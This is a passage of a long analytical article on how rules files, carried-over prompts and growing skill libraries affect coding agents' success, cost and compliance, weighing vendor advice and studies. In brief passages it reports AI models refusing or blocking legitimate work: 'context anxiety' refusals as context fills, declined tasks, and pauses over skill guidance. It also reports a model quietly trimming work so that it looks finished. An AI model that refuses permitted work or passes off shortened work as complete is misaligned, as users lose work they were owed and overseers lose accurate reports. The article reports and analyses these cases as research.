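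Other evaluations that Dhuri cites do little to settle whether guidance files affect success rates. Dhuri says Zhang and colleagues found a gain, but most of it probably came from their low baseline. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Claude Code passed 24 of 45 runs without a file and 25 with one, while Codex passed 30 of 51 without a file and 29 with one.

Khatri also looked at four near misses, in which the agent failed only a few hidden tests, and judged that none came from a missing fact about the project. In one, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri then reran two of the near misses with both agents, and the rules file never turned a consistently failing task into a passing one. Two tasks are far too few to show that it never could, but they illustrate why a guide to conventions and commands may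 not change the success rate.

### How task choice, language and content could explain the differences

Differences between agents can't fully explain why Lulla's and Gloaguen's studies disagree about speed and cost, because the disagreement also exists within Codex. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri describes Lulla's study as using Codex and Gloaguen's as using Claude, and suggests that each drew on tasks that happened to be borderline for its own agent. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with two models, and Lulla and colleagues did not measure success.

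The two studies do disagree. With developers' files, GPT-5.2 took more steps in Gloaguen's study and used 20% more reasoning tokens, which normally count as output. In Lulla's study, GPT-5.2-Codex, a closely related model in the same harness, produced less output. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, and neither study isolates their effects.

One difference is the size of the tasks. Lulla and colleagues accepted only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files. Gloaguen's new tasks averaged 119 changed lines, and the largest had nearly 2,000. On a small task, an agent may spend much of its time finding out how the project works, so a file that explains this could save a large share of the run. On a larger task, the same saving would be a smaller share of the run, and an instruction to test thoroughly would apply to more code. This is an inference, since neither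 study reports how the file's effect varied with the size of the change.

The programming language could also matter. Gloaguen's tasks were all in Python, which is very common in training data, so the models may already know its usual tools and conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that files might help more with rarer languages. Lulla and colleagues don't mention restricting their study to one language, but they don't compare results between languages either, so the explanation remains untested.

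The content of the files is the best-supported explanation. Lulla and colleagues kept only projects whose files covered coding conventions and the project's structure and purpose. That left 26 of 89 eligible projects, from which they drew 10 at random. Gloaguen and colleagues used whatever file a suitable project had. Selecting for useful content should favour the files, but it can't be the full explanation, because most of the developer-written files in Gloaguen's study also described the project's structure.

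Whether an instruction adds work or prevents it may matter more. One of Khatri's three projects was opshin, a compiler also in Gloaguen's benchmark. Its rules file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with the file in its prompt, and the average attempt took 34 minutes with the file instead of 45. Khatri found this pattern after the main analysis, on only five tasks, so it could be due to chance. On another project, where tests run quickly and there was little to warn about, Claude Code took 82 seconds longer with the file than without it.

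## Prompts carried over from older models

The studies of rules files kept each model fixed and varied the instructions, but in everyday use the instructions often stay the same while the vendor replaces the model. Developers write many instructions to correct something a particular model does badly, such as giving up a search too early. If the next model doesn't have that fault, the same instruction can cause the opposite one. An early example involved the code editor Cursor and OpenAI's model GPT-5.

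### A thoroughness rule that made GPT-5 search too much

Cursor's system prompt had a section named `maximize_context_understanding`, which began "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" and told the model to get the full picture before replying. The *GPT-5 prompting guide* (Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson, 2025) reports that this worked well with older models, which otherwise looked at too little of the code. GPT-5 already gathered information readily, so on small tasks the instruction often made it search repeatedly when it had enough to act.

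Suppose the online shop's agent has to correct a spelling mistake on a button. An older model might fix the first button it finds and miss the same mistake on the refunds page, so telling it to be thorough would help. A newer model that already looks for other copies doesn't benefit from the instruction, and may respond to it by also reading the payment code and the import script.

Cursor removed "maximize_" from the section's name and softened the wording. The new version told the model to gather more information if it had made an edit that might only partly fulfil the request and wasn't confident about it. This limited the rule, which had applied to every task, to cases where the model had a reason for doubt. Cursor's team then saw GPT-5 make better decisions about when to search. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* turned the case into a general tip, "Avoid overly firm language".

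The case is better evidence of wasted work than of failed tasks. Kotha and colleagues describe repeated searches but give no success rates from before or after the change. Unnecessary searching could lower the success rate, for instance by filling the prompt with irrelevant text, but OpenAI doesn't report this effect.

### A clinic prompt whose rules conflict

A contradiction in a prompt can also lower a new model's performance even if it had little effect on the previous model. Kotha and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that contains two conflicts, written for an assistant that books medical appointments and sorts patients by urgency. OpenAI wrote the prompt to demonstrate the problem, so it doesn't document a failure at a real clinic.

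| Rule | Conflicting rule | OpenAI's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Never schedule an appointment without consent recorded in the patient's chart | In the most urgent cases, assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient | Assign the slot after informing the patient |
| Always look up the patient's profile before doing anything else | In an emergency, tell the patient to call 911 immediately | Skip the lookup in an emergency |

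Suppose a patient with a high fever needs to be seen the same day, and the chart has no record of consent. One rule forbids the booking and the other requires it. Another line lets the assistant hold a slot tentatively if the consent status is unknown, so the model has to decide whether a tentative hold counts as scheduling and whether a missing record counts as "unknown". OpenAI's fix doesn't fully settle this, because it relies on informing the patient, which is not the same as getting consent.

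In the second conflict, the assistant could look up the profile first and give the emergency advice straight afterwards. That arguably obeys both rules literally, but it delays advice that can't wait, and a log of the conversation would still show that the assistant had followed its instructions.

A model that follows instructions loosely tends to pick one of two conflicting rules. Kotha and colleagues report that GPT-5 instead uses reasoning tokens to look for a way to satisfy both, so contradictions can damage it more than other models. This takes time and money, and the resulting compromise may be one that nobody intended. The problem may also be harder to notice, because a loose model that picks a rule at random gives varying results that someone may question, whereas a careful model may produce the same bad reading every time. That last point is an inference, since OpenAI published no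 comparison of the two kinds of model on this prompt.

Thariq Shihipar's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a milder effect. Some requests in Anthropic's own use of Claude Code contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments" because the system prompt, skills and user's request conflicted. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to think more carefully first.

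OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* (April 2026) warns that when instructions conflict, a higher reasoning effort can lead to overthinking, unnecessary searches and worse output. A deployer who responds to poor results by raising the effort setting may therefore make them worse.

### How OpenAI's advice changed from model to model

Three months after telling developers to tone down their demands on GPT-5, OpenAI published nearly the opposite advice for GPT-5.1, which could stop before finishing a long task and sometimes gave answers too short to be complete. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) therefore recommends stressing persistence and completeness, and offers a sample instruction to "be extremely biased for action". The earlier advice concerns searching and the later advice concerns finishing, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a blanket demand for thoroughness affects both.

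The advice continued to shift in 2026, as OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* show.

| Model | Tendency OpenAI describes | What OpenAI advises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Gathers information eagerly | Soften demands for thoroughness |
| GPT-5.1 | May stop early or answer too briefly | Stress persistence and completeness |
| GPT-5.5 | Follows prompts literally and thoroughly | Define success and when to stop |
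| GPT-5.6 | Persistent, and more concise than GPT-5.5 | State once which actions need approval; recheck rules about brevity |
| GPT-6 Astra | Asks more questions, writes more detailed answers and may over-test small changes | Encourage it to carry on; specify the style and the amount of testing |

A "Be concise" instruction carried over from an older model can make GPT-5.6 leave out too much, but it may be useful again with GPT-6 Astra. Repeating a permission rule such as "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe, expected actions. GPT-6 Astra is more inclined to ask questions, so the same repetition could delay it more often, although OpenAI doesn't report testing this.

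For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises against carrying over every instruction from an older prompt. It recommends starting with the smallest prompt that still makes the product work as required, then adjusting it against representative examples. Older prompts often prescribe each step because earlier models needed help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, those instructions can add noise, "narrow the model's search space" or make answers mechanical.

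In the online shop, such a prompt might tell the agent to inspect the checkout folder, then the refunds folder, and then make the change. With these steps, a weak model would at least check both folders. Without them, a stronger model might search the whole project for code that compares discount codes and find a third copy in the import script, which it would miss if it followed the steps literally.

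OpenAI also recommends keeping words such as ALWAYS and NEVER for rules with no exceptions, such as safety rules and required output fields. In the clinic prompt, the consent rule was probably meant to have no exceptions, but "Always look up the patient profile" needed one for emergencies.

For matters of judgement, OpenAI prefers rules that tell the model how to decide. One example tells the model to begin with a single broad search when answering ordinary questions. It may search again only under listed conditions, such as a missing fact or a user's request for complete coverage, and never just to improve its phrasing. Unlike "Be THOROUGH", this rule specifies when to continue and when to stop, which helps both models that search too much and models that search too little.

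OpenAI strongly recommends auditing skills and rules files when using GPT-6 Astra, because the model can be more sensitive to the instructions in them. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill may cause it to pause and block work early. To prevent this, OpenAI suggests stating explicitly that the user's instructions outrank the skill's. Developers can also tell the model to name the file and quote the instruction responsible whenever a skill makes it pause or depart from the user's intent.

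That request should work best for pauses, which the user can already see. It is less reliable when the model fails to detect that it has departed from the user's intent, as with Codex CLI's idempotency keys.

### Capital letters and repeated checks

Anthropic has seen the same problem with instructions about tools. Developers used to write lines like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because older Claude models often failed to use a tool when they should have. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so the same line may now make them use the tool too often. Anthropic recommends writing a plain "Use this tool when..." instead, and removing instructions such as "If in doubt, use [tool]", which cause overuse in Opus 4.6.

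People sometimes write a rule knowing it will be wrong for some tasks. Claude Code's system prompt used to tell the model to write no comments by default and never to write long ones. Anthropic knew this would be bad advice for very complex code, or for users with other preferences, but accepted that because older models wrote so many incorrect comments without the rule. Newer models decide well on their own when to comment. The replacement rule tells them to match the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented.

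Two models from the same generation can need different instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to remove lines such as "use a subagent to verify", because Opus 5 checks its work without being told. Anthropic found that removing them saved tokens with no loss in quality. Yet *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends telling that model to check its work with subagents during long runs. Task length may explain part of the difference, but the same line about verification won't always suit both models.

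Anthropic also warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its output. Some harnesses show the model how many tokens it has left to help it plan long tasks. In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally reacts to this count by proposing a new session or trimming its own work. The trimming is harder to notice than the proposal because the shortened work may look finished. Anthropic advises hiding the count or, if that isn't possible, telling the model that it has plenty of room.

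### Code reviewers told to report only serious bugs

Teams often ask an AI code reviewer to report only serious problems so they don't have to read many minor remarks, such as those about variable names. An older model might follow this instruction loosely and still report a possible bug. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 might follow "only report high-severity issues" literally and report less. The company recommends asking for all issues and filtering them in a separate pass.

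A loss of this kind would almost inevitably go unnoticed, because the review still arrives on time and its shorter list of problems looks just like a review of good code.

The available numbers are weak evidence that this happens. Flores and Vijay (2026), writing for the code-review company CodeRabbit, tested the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on 100 proposed changes to open-source projects and compared it with the mix of models CodeRabbit was already using. With Opus 4.8, critical findings fell from 35 to 29 and major findings from 119 to 81. Their "working explanation" is that Opus 4.8 follows cautious review instructions more literally than earlier models did.

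The fall in critical findings could easily be chance. If findings occur independently, the difference between two counts of this size has a standard deviation of about eight, and the observed difference was six. The fall in major findings is less likely to be chance. But minor findings and trivial remarks both roughly doubled, and a model that literally obeyed an instruction to report only serious issues should have cut those first. Opus 4.8 may simply have given lower severity ratings to some of the same bugs. The whole system also found what a senior reviewer would have flagged on 72% of changes, up from 68%, which doesn't suggest a general failure to report bugs.

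Flores and Vijay advise dropping the cautious wording, but give no results for Opus 4.8 with and without it. Anthropic offers the same explanation, but the two sources may not be independent, since both use the example "only report high-severity issues" and one may have influenced the other. The advice is still sensible, because a team can check what a separate filter removed but can't inspect bugs that the reviewer never wrote down.

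### What the vendors' numbers measure

Most of this guidance comes from companies describing their own models and products. They have seen far more use of them than any outside researcher, and they have little reason to invent problems with their customers' prompts. But they mostly publish advice without the experiments behind it, and they can benefit from blaming an old prompt for a new model's poor results.

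OpenAI reports that in a sample of internal coding-agent runs with GPT-5.6, leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10 to 15% while cutting total tokens by 41 to 66% and cost by 33 to 67%. It calls these ranges directional and doesn't say how many tasks the sample included, how it chose them, or whether the score improvement is relative or in percentage points.

Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports that the long prompt its writer captured had 2,686 words. The short one for Opus had 830 words, a cut of 69%, or 514 with the memory feature off, a cut of 81%.

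Anthropic's result suggests that the deleted text had stopped helping. It doesn't show that the text was harmful, since the company reports no gain in success. The conclusion also depends on evaluations that can detect a loss. In April, Anthropic's first set of evaluations had shown no problem with the word limits during weeks of testing.

Neither company's figures show that the instructions became harmful because the model changed. OpenAI's longer prompts may have been just as bad for GPT-5.5. To separate a rule that went stale from one that was always bad, a tester would have to run both the old and the new model with and without the rule. With *S* as the success rate, the change in the rule's effect is

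(*S*ₙₑᵥᵥ, with − *S*ₙₑᵥᵥ, without) − (*S*ₒₗₔ, with − *S*ₒₗₔ, without).

Suppose a rule raises the old model's success rate from 60% to 66% and lowers the new model's from 80% to 77%. The rule's effect is nine points worse on the new model. If each of the four scores comes from one run of 100 tasks, that difference has a standard deviation of about nine points, so the tester couldn't tell it from chance. None of these companies has published such a comparison, and a convincing one would need many more runs.

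### Separate prompts for each model at Cursor

Cursor deals with the problem by rewriting its harness as models change. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz, April 2026) describes the guardrails Cursor built for its first coding agent in late 2024, when models were much worse at choosing what to read. The harness showed the agent style and type errors after every edit. When the agent asked for too few lines of a file, the harness gave it more. It also limited how many tools the agent could call in one turn. Each session began with information such as the project's folder layout and code that seemed related to the user's request.

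Most of that is gone. The agent still gets a few facts at the start, such as the operating system and the files the user viewed recently, but it now fetches most other information itself. Such guardrails can become harmful as models improve. For example, a limit on tool calls can stop a weak model from repeating itself, but it can also cut short a strong model's useful search. Heule and Katz don't report how much each removal improved results, so some of the guardrails may have been unnecessary rather than harmful by the time they were removed.

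Cursor also writes different prompts for different vendors' models, and even for different versions of a model. Heule and Katz find that OpenAI's models follow instructions more literally, while Claude is more tolerant of imprecise ones. OpenAI trained its models to edit files by writing patches (lists of changes), while Anthropic trained its models to replace one piece of text with another. Both can use either tool, but the unfamiliar one takes more reasoning and leads to more mistakes. A default that suits one vendor's model can therefore make another's perform worse, even if it contains no bad advice.

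When Cursor gets early access to a model, it starts with the harness for the closest existing model and spends weeks adjusting it, using offline evaluations, its staff's experience and, later, live experiments. OpenAI recommends a fresh baseline instead. Starting from an existing prompt is riskier for a team that tests less, because every old instruction stays until someone finds a reason to remove it. Starting fresh is also risky, because a deleted line may have protected against a rare failure that the new tests don't cover.

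Some model quirks appear only in use. One model that Cursor tested began to refuse work as its context filled up, on the grounds that the task seemed too big. Heule and Katz call this "context anxiety" and reduced it by changing the prompt. The behaviour resembles Fable 5's reaction to a token count, but they don't name the model or describe what triggered it.

A company that controls its harness can match its prompt to the model. A software project usually can't, because everyone's agents read the same AGENTS.md, and one developer may use GPT-6 Astra while another uses a smaller model. According to a post preserved in The Code/X Archive, guidance that helps OpenAI's cheaper Sol and Luna models may constrain Astra too much. Its example is a rule that requires the agent to read a stack of documents before every edit, which is excessive for correcting a typo. If the Astra user deletes the rule,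 their agent may work better, but a colleague's agent running a smaller model may get worse.

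## Rules files and skill libraries that grow over time

Rules written for an older model usually stay in the file after the model changes, and developers keep adding new ones. Skill libraries grow in much the same way. There is strong evidence that both accumulate, but much weaker evidence that this lowers the success rate. Several experiments that seem to show a drop measured something else.

### Why rules are easy to add and hard to remove

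Suppose the online shop's agent fixes the discount codes at the checkout but forgets the refunds page. A developer adds the rule "Always check the refunds page", and the next correct fix seems to confirm that the rule works. Deleting the rule a year later brings no similar encouragement, because nothing visible changes if the agent no longer needs it, and the old failure comes back if it does.

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in the rules files of 1,867 GitHub repositories. The average file more than tripled its number of instructions over its recorded lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. Rewrites that cut at least three quarters of a file accounted for 67.2% of the instructions lost. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a first rewrite, growth per saved change rose from 2.8% before the rewrite to 4.8% after it.

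Outside these rewrites, developers were less likely to delete an instruction the older it was. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added it, and only 0.9% of the instructions record a reason. If the chance of deletion shrinks by a constant factor with each saved change, the chances add up to a finite total, so some share *S* of instructions will never go. With *A* new instructions per change, the file's expected size after *t* changes is then roughly

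*A* × *S* × *t*,

which grows without limit. In the GitHub data, the chance of deletion halved about every three changes, and the estimate for *S* was 74.5%. The data are observational, so forgetting is only the best fit among the explanations Chakrabarti tested.

Testing which rules are still necessary is also hard because rules can overlap. If two rules both lead the agent to the refunds page, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both brings the failure back. Ruling out every such interaction among *n* rules could take 2ⁿ tests, or about 550 billion for a file with 39 rules.

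Not every new rule responds to a failure. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) examined 1,540 rule changes and surveyed developers. The developers said they mostly changed rules to correct the AI's mistakes, but the change records suggest they more often added background about the project.

### Six weeks of failures and fixes in one repository

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's case study *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* documents the whole cycle in a personal repository for job applications, language study and deadlines, which three agent tools edited daily under a shared AGENTS.md. Between 4 September and 15 October 2026, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi logged every repeatable failure and its fix. Any mistake likely to recur had to lead to a written rule or an automated check, but there was no mechanism for retiring old ones.

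The log contains 118 failures, three of them from outside the six weeks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi responded to 23 with a new or edited written rule, to 38 with code such as a script or check, and to 57 by correcting the affected document. AGENTS.md grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. A new check then capped its length, and it had shrunk to 1,435 words by the end of the study. But rules had moved into skills and folder-level files, and total rule text rose from 4,921 words to 17,366. The study's only manual clean-up cut the total by 32%. Three weeks later, the total had grown by 27%, to 15,122 words.

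After the fixes, 39 failures recurred and 8 did not. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, mostly because the study ended within a week of the fix. A failure counted as recurring if any failure of the same kind happened again, so the high recurrence doesn't mean the fixes were useless. The most common kind was stale documentation, with 48 cases, 35 of which came from audits on a single day. Each automated check stopped the form of staleness it covered, and a different form appeared within nine days.

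Some fixes caused new problems. A guard against dangerous commands blocked a harmless edit that quoted one. A background job, added to keep agents from editing outdated copies, sometimes caused file conflicts while the agents were working. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did not measure whether the growing rule text made the agents less successful.

### Whether the agent still needed the fixes

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed five of the failures with Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times without the fix and three times with it.

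| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated skill counts in the documentation | Automated check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a long dash in a cover letter | Automated check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping uncommitted work with a Git command | Command guard | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
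| Overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

The reversed decision is the main evidence that lessons remain after the failures that prompted them have stopped. The cover-letter test is weaker evidence because both copies contained a written ban on long dashes. In the Git test, no run attempted the dangerous command, so the guard had nothing to block. Zero failures in three runs is also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. The original mistakes came from Claude Opus models and Google's Antigravity tool, so the replays did not simply compare an old version of one model with a new one.

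A rule can also fail to help even when the problem it targets still occurs. The older Sonnet 4.5 overestimated task times in two of three runs with the rule and in two of three without it. Replays like these are quick and cheap, at least for testing one fix at a time. The 30 runs with Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

### Bloat, contradictions and other smells

Programmers use the word "smell" for a sign that something is probably wrong with code. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) used 14 articles, including vendors' advice, to list six smells in rules files. They then checked the files of 100 popular open-source projects for these smells. They identified two of them with simple cut-offs. A language model flagged the other four, and one of the researchers reviewed its findings.

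| Smell | What it means | Files flagged | Confirmed on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint Leakage | Repeats style rules that automated tools already enforce | 62 | 58 |
| Context Bloat | Has 200 lines or more | 42 | Not applicable |
| Skill Leakage | Includes specialised instructions that belong in a skill | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting Instructions | Contains rules that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
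| Init Fossilization | Has never changed since its creation | 24 | Not applicable |
| Blind Reference | Points to a document without explaining its purpose | 16 | 14 |

The paper's headline figures use the flagged counts, so they include 24 false alarms. Contradictions were the hardest to identify. One confirmed case was a file with an instruction to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and a later instruction to put them in `packages/components`. Contradictions were more common in long files. About 81% of the files that contained them were bloated, compared with 42% of all files.

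These smells are practitioners' warnings, and dos Santos and colleagues did not test whether any of them lowers the success rate. The 200-line limit comes from Anthropic, which says in its documentation that longer files reduce adherence to instructions.

A common remedy for bloat is to move specialised instructions into skills. This shortens the text the agent always reads, but the agent then has to choose the right skill.

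### How a growing skill library could mislead an agent

In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), from the team that tested the eighteen coding rules, describe how that choice might get worse. They study systems in which a model writes skills from its own failures and keeps them for later tasks. They define drift as the point where the expected success rate with the library falls below the rate with no skills.

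Suppose the shop's agent writes a skill after each failure involving discount codes. It soon has one on comparing codes, one on codes at the checkout and one on voucher text, all of them correct. According to Zhang and colleagues, drift then happens in three stages:

1. The library keeps every skill because nobody checks which ones improve results.
2. The software that selects skills matches the wording of a task against their descriptions. Near-duplicates crowd the shortlist, and the one skill that mentions refunds drops out.
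3. The model receives a skill that doesn't fit the task, follows it and fails. No error appears, so the task just looks difficult.

The researchers' remedy was to retire skills with poor results, limit the library to 50 active skills, and give the model guidelines for writing skills. They tested it on 100 short Python problems that Claude Opus 4.7 could not solve reliably. The model wrote skills from its failures on 60 of the problems, and they measured its success on the other 40. It answered each problem in a single reply, without tools. The researchers ran each set-up three times, for 100 rounds each time.

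| Set-up | Change in success rate from first to last ten rounds, in points | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full remedy | +32.8 | 50 |
| Limit raised to 100 skills | +31.7 | 100 |
| No writing guidelines | +18.7 | 50 |
| Closest match always used | +7.7 | 42 |
| Skills written but never used | +0.2 | 42 |
| Much stricter retirement | −1.9 | 2 |

With the full remedy, the success rate rose from 25.8% in the first round to an average of 58.4% over the last ten. The model started with no skills, so this gain was not a recovery from an earlier loss. The experiment shows that a well-managed library can help, but it didn't test whether an unmanaged one does harm, because every set-up limited the library's growth.

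The closest test, a limit of 100, gave nearly the same average gain as a limit of 50, although the gains in its three runs ranged from 17 to 44 points. Switching off either of two safeguards against near-duplicates slightly raised the gain. Both results are evidence against the crowding explanation, at least for libraries of this size.

The evidence that selection matters is stronger. In the full remedy, a model reviewed the shortlist and could use no skill at all. When the software always supplied the closest match instead, most of the gain disappeared. A poor choice of skill therefore lowers performance even in a library of about 40 skills.

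The only set-up that got worse had deleted nearly all its skills, so growth can't explain the fall. The fall may also be due to chance, as the three runs changed by −0.5, −2.7 and −2.5 points (p ≈ 0.11 against no change).

The rule for retiring skills has a flaw too. It scores each skill as

(successes − failures) / trials

and retires it after 100 trials if the score is −0.10 or lower, which means a success rate of 45% or less. This score doesn't compare results with and without the skill. A skill that raised success from 25% to 44% on hard problems would score −0.12 and go, while a useless skill for easy problems would stay. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their limits keep expected success from falling more than 35 points below the no-skill rate. With a starting rate of 25.8%, that guarantees nothing, and they acknowledge that the bound is loose.

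*Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the same study, reports a gain of 22 points for an agent working on real software issues. That figure overstates the gain because it is the peak over 20 rounds. In the Python experiment, even the set-up that never used its skills peaked nine points above its starting rate.

### Measurements with larger libraries

*Skill-Use* (2026) tested selection more directly by placing one relevant skill alongside 0, 9, 19 or 29 random ones. Most models reliably picked the right skill when it was alone. Selection got worse with ten skills, especially for weaker models, and changed little after that. In most failures, the model called no skill. This pattern suggests that models do worse because they have to choose at all, more than because the library keeps growing. But random skills are easier to tell apart than near-duplicates, so the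 test may understate the problem that Zhang and colleagues describe.

*SkillOps* (2026) tested libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills and found that the effect of library size depended on how an agent searched them. With one search method, the success rate fell from 42.7% with the smallest library to 35.9% with the largest. With another, it rose from 42.7% to 49.0%, and with two more it hardly changed. The larger libraries also contained a higher share of defective skills, so the fall may not be due to size.

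In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents' success dropped substantially as choosing skills got harder. Agents did best when they were instructed to load expert-written skills, worse when they had to decide for themselves what to load, and worse still when those skills were mixed with others.

The quality of the skills in a library may matter more than their number. *SkillFlow* (2026) found that once a model had stored an incorrect skill, the mistake often carried over to later tasks, and that improvement depended more on repairing bad skills than on the number of skills. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that had grown to 50 rules and 2,930 words through repeated patches. Many of the patches were individually correct but useless elsewhere, such as repairs to cells P6:Q6.

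### Skills written by experts and by the model

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much good skills help. The benchmark has 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each task comes with skills that explain how to do that kind of work without giving the answer. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times per task, with and without the skills, and scored the results with hidden tests.

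Skills raised the average success rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering. These figures probably overstate what a typical skill would add, because the benchmark accepted only tasks that are much easier with skills.

Agents succeeded less often with skills than without them on 13 of the 87 tasks. The two largest drops were 7.4 percentage points, or four runs out of 54, and chance could produce drops of that size on a few tasks. Records of the agents' work give better evidence that skills can do harm. Some skills prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure or replaced a better method that the agent would have chosen. Others directed the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. Li and colleagues trace all three problems to skills written as one correct procedure,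 with no mention of when it doesn't apply.

Three of the combinations were also tested with skills the model had written itself. The model wrote skills for the task in one session, then attempted the task in a fresh session with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
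| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

In one task, the self-written skill contained an incorrect warning that a 3D scan's measurements were in millimetres. The agent trusted it and calculated a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand, though every other step was correct. But bad advice can't explain the whole loss. In 10 of 12 records the researchers inspected from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never looked at the self-written skills. In Claude Code, both sessions shared one workspace, and writing the skills sometimes displaced work on the task.

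The size of the loss also varies between experiments. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, quotes an average loss of 1.3 points from an earlier edition of SkillsBench. On the same benchmark, *Skill∞* (October 2026) reported 45.5% without skills, 42.9% with skills the model wrote itself and 56.4% with expert-written ones. An automated method that optimised skills reached 60.7%. Models can therefore produce useful skills, but untested first drafts seem to help little or even lower performance.

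### Number, layout or combination

If a large configuration does harm, the cause could be the number of instructions, their arrangement, or how they combine. McMillan tested arrangement in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6, using one rule that required a marker comment in each function. The tests varied the length of the rules file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule.

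None of the four had a detectable effect on how often the agent added the marker. The data were 10 to 20 times more likely if length and contradictions had no effect than if they had one. The results for position and the number of files were inconclusive. The experiment had at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point difference, but for file length it had only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

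Compliance varied more with the work itself. It differed by 26.2 points between two of the tasks. Within a session, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function. If the fall were steady, an agent that complied 90% of the time at first would comply 79% of the time after 15 more functions. The actual pattern was uneven, and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis.

These results cast doubt on the 200-line limit, but they don't show that an agent can obey 500 lines of rules. McMillan checked only one simple rule, surrounded by typical project text. Contradictions may also do harm that the marker doesn't reveal. The second file banned comments inside functions, so an agent broke that rule each time it added the marker.

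Other benchmarks vary the number of requirements that a single answer must meet. According to Chakrabarti, two of them, FollowBench and WildIFEval, found that models follow instructions less well as requirements accumulate. Chakrabarti also cites *How many instructions can LLMs follow at once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) for the view that this decline limits how many instructions a prompt can usefully hold. Some decline is inevitable if an answer passes only by meeting every requirement. A model that follows each of 39 independent rules 98% of the time will follow all of them only 45% of the time, even if the rules don't interfere with each other. A rules file is less demanding, because most of its rules don't apply to any one task.

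Just shortening a rules file doesn't necessarily help either. Chakrabarti compared versions of the rules files from 11 real projects and used AI judges to decide how often the relevant instructions were satisfied.

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project's own rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
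| Pruned by an agent | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by an agent that could see why each rule existed | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The shortest version did worst. What people removed seems to have mattered more than how much they removed. The paper's advertised improvement of 17.7% is a relative gain over the projects' own rewrites, and the gain over the original files was only 2.1 points.

These experiments measured compliance rather than success. In the study of the eighteen coding rules, success showed no clear rise or fall between 0 and 50 rules.

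That leaves combination. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* tested its 27 combinations of output format, role and urgency with five OpenAI models on 164 short Python problems. For each prompt with all three kinds of constraint, Jadhav and colleagues compared the actual success rate with a forecast that adds up the separate effects:

interaction = actual − (baseline + effect of format + effect of role + effect of urgency).

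The most cited result is an interaction of −12.2 points for GPT-4o-mini when the prompt combined JSON output, an expert role and moderate urgency. If the gains from the separate constraints had added up, the model would have scored 85.4%, but it scored 73.2%. It had scored 73.8% with no constraints, so the combination lowered its score by only 0.6 points, or one problem out of 164.

The same is true of most combinations that the paper describes as degradation. Of the eight prompts with all three kinds of constraint, six beat the unconstrained prompt on GPT-4o-mini, while on GPT-4o seven did and one tied. The forecast is also sensitive to the baseline, because each separate effect is measured against it. If the baseline came out one point too low by chance, the forecast would be two points too high. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version showed no consistent interaction.

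The experiment supports testing a whole prompt as well as its parts, because results for the parts poorly predicted the result for the whole. But it tested old models writing single functions, and it gives little reason to think that combining harmless instructions makes an agent fail.

### Following the rules and finishing the task

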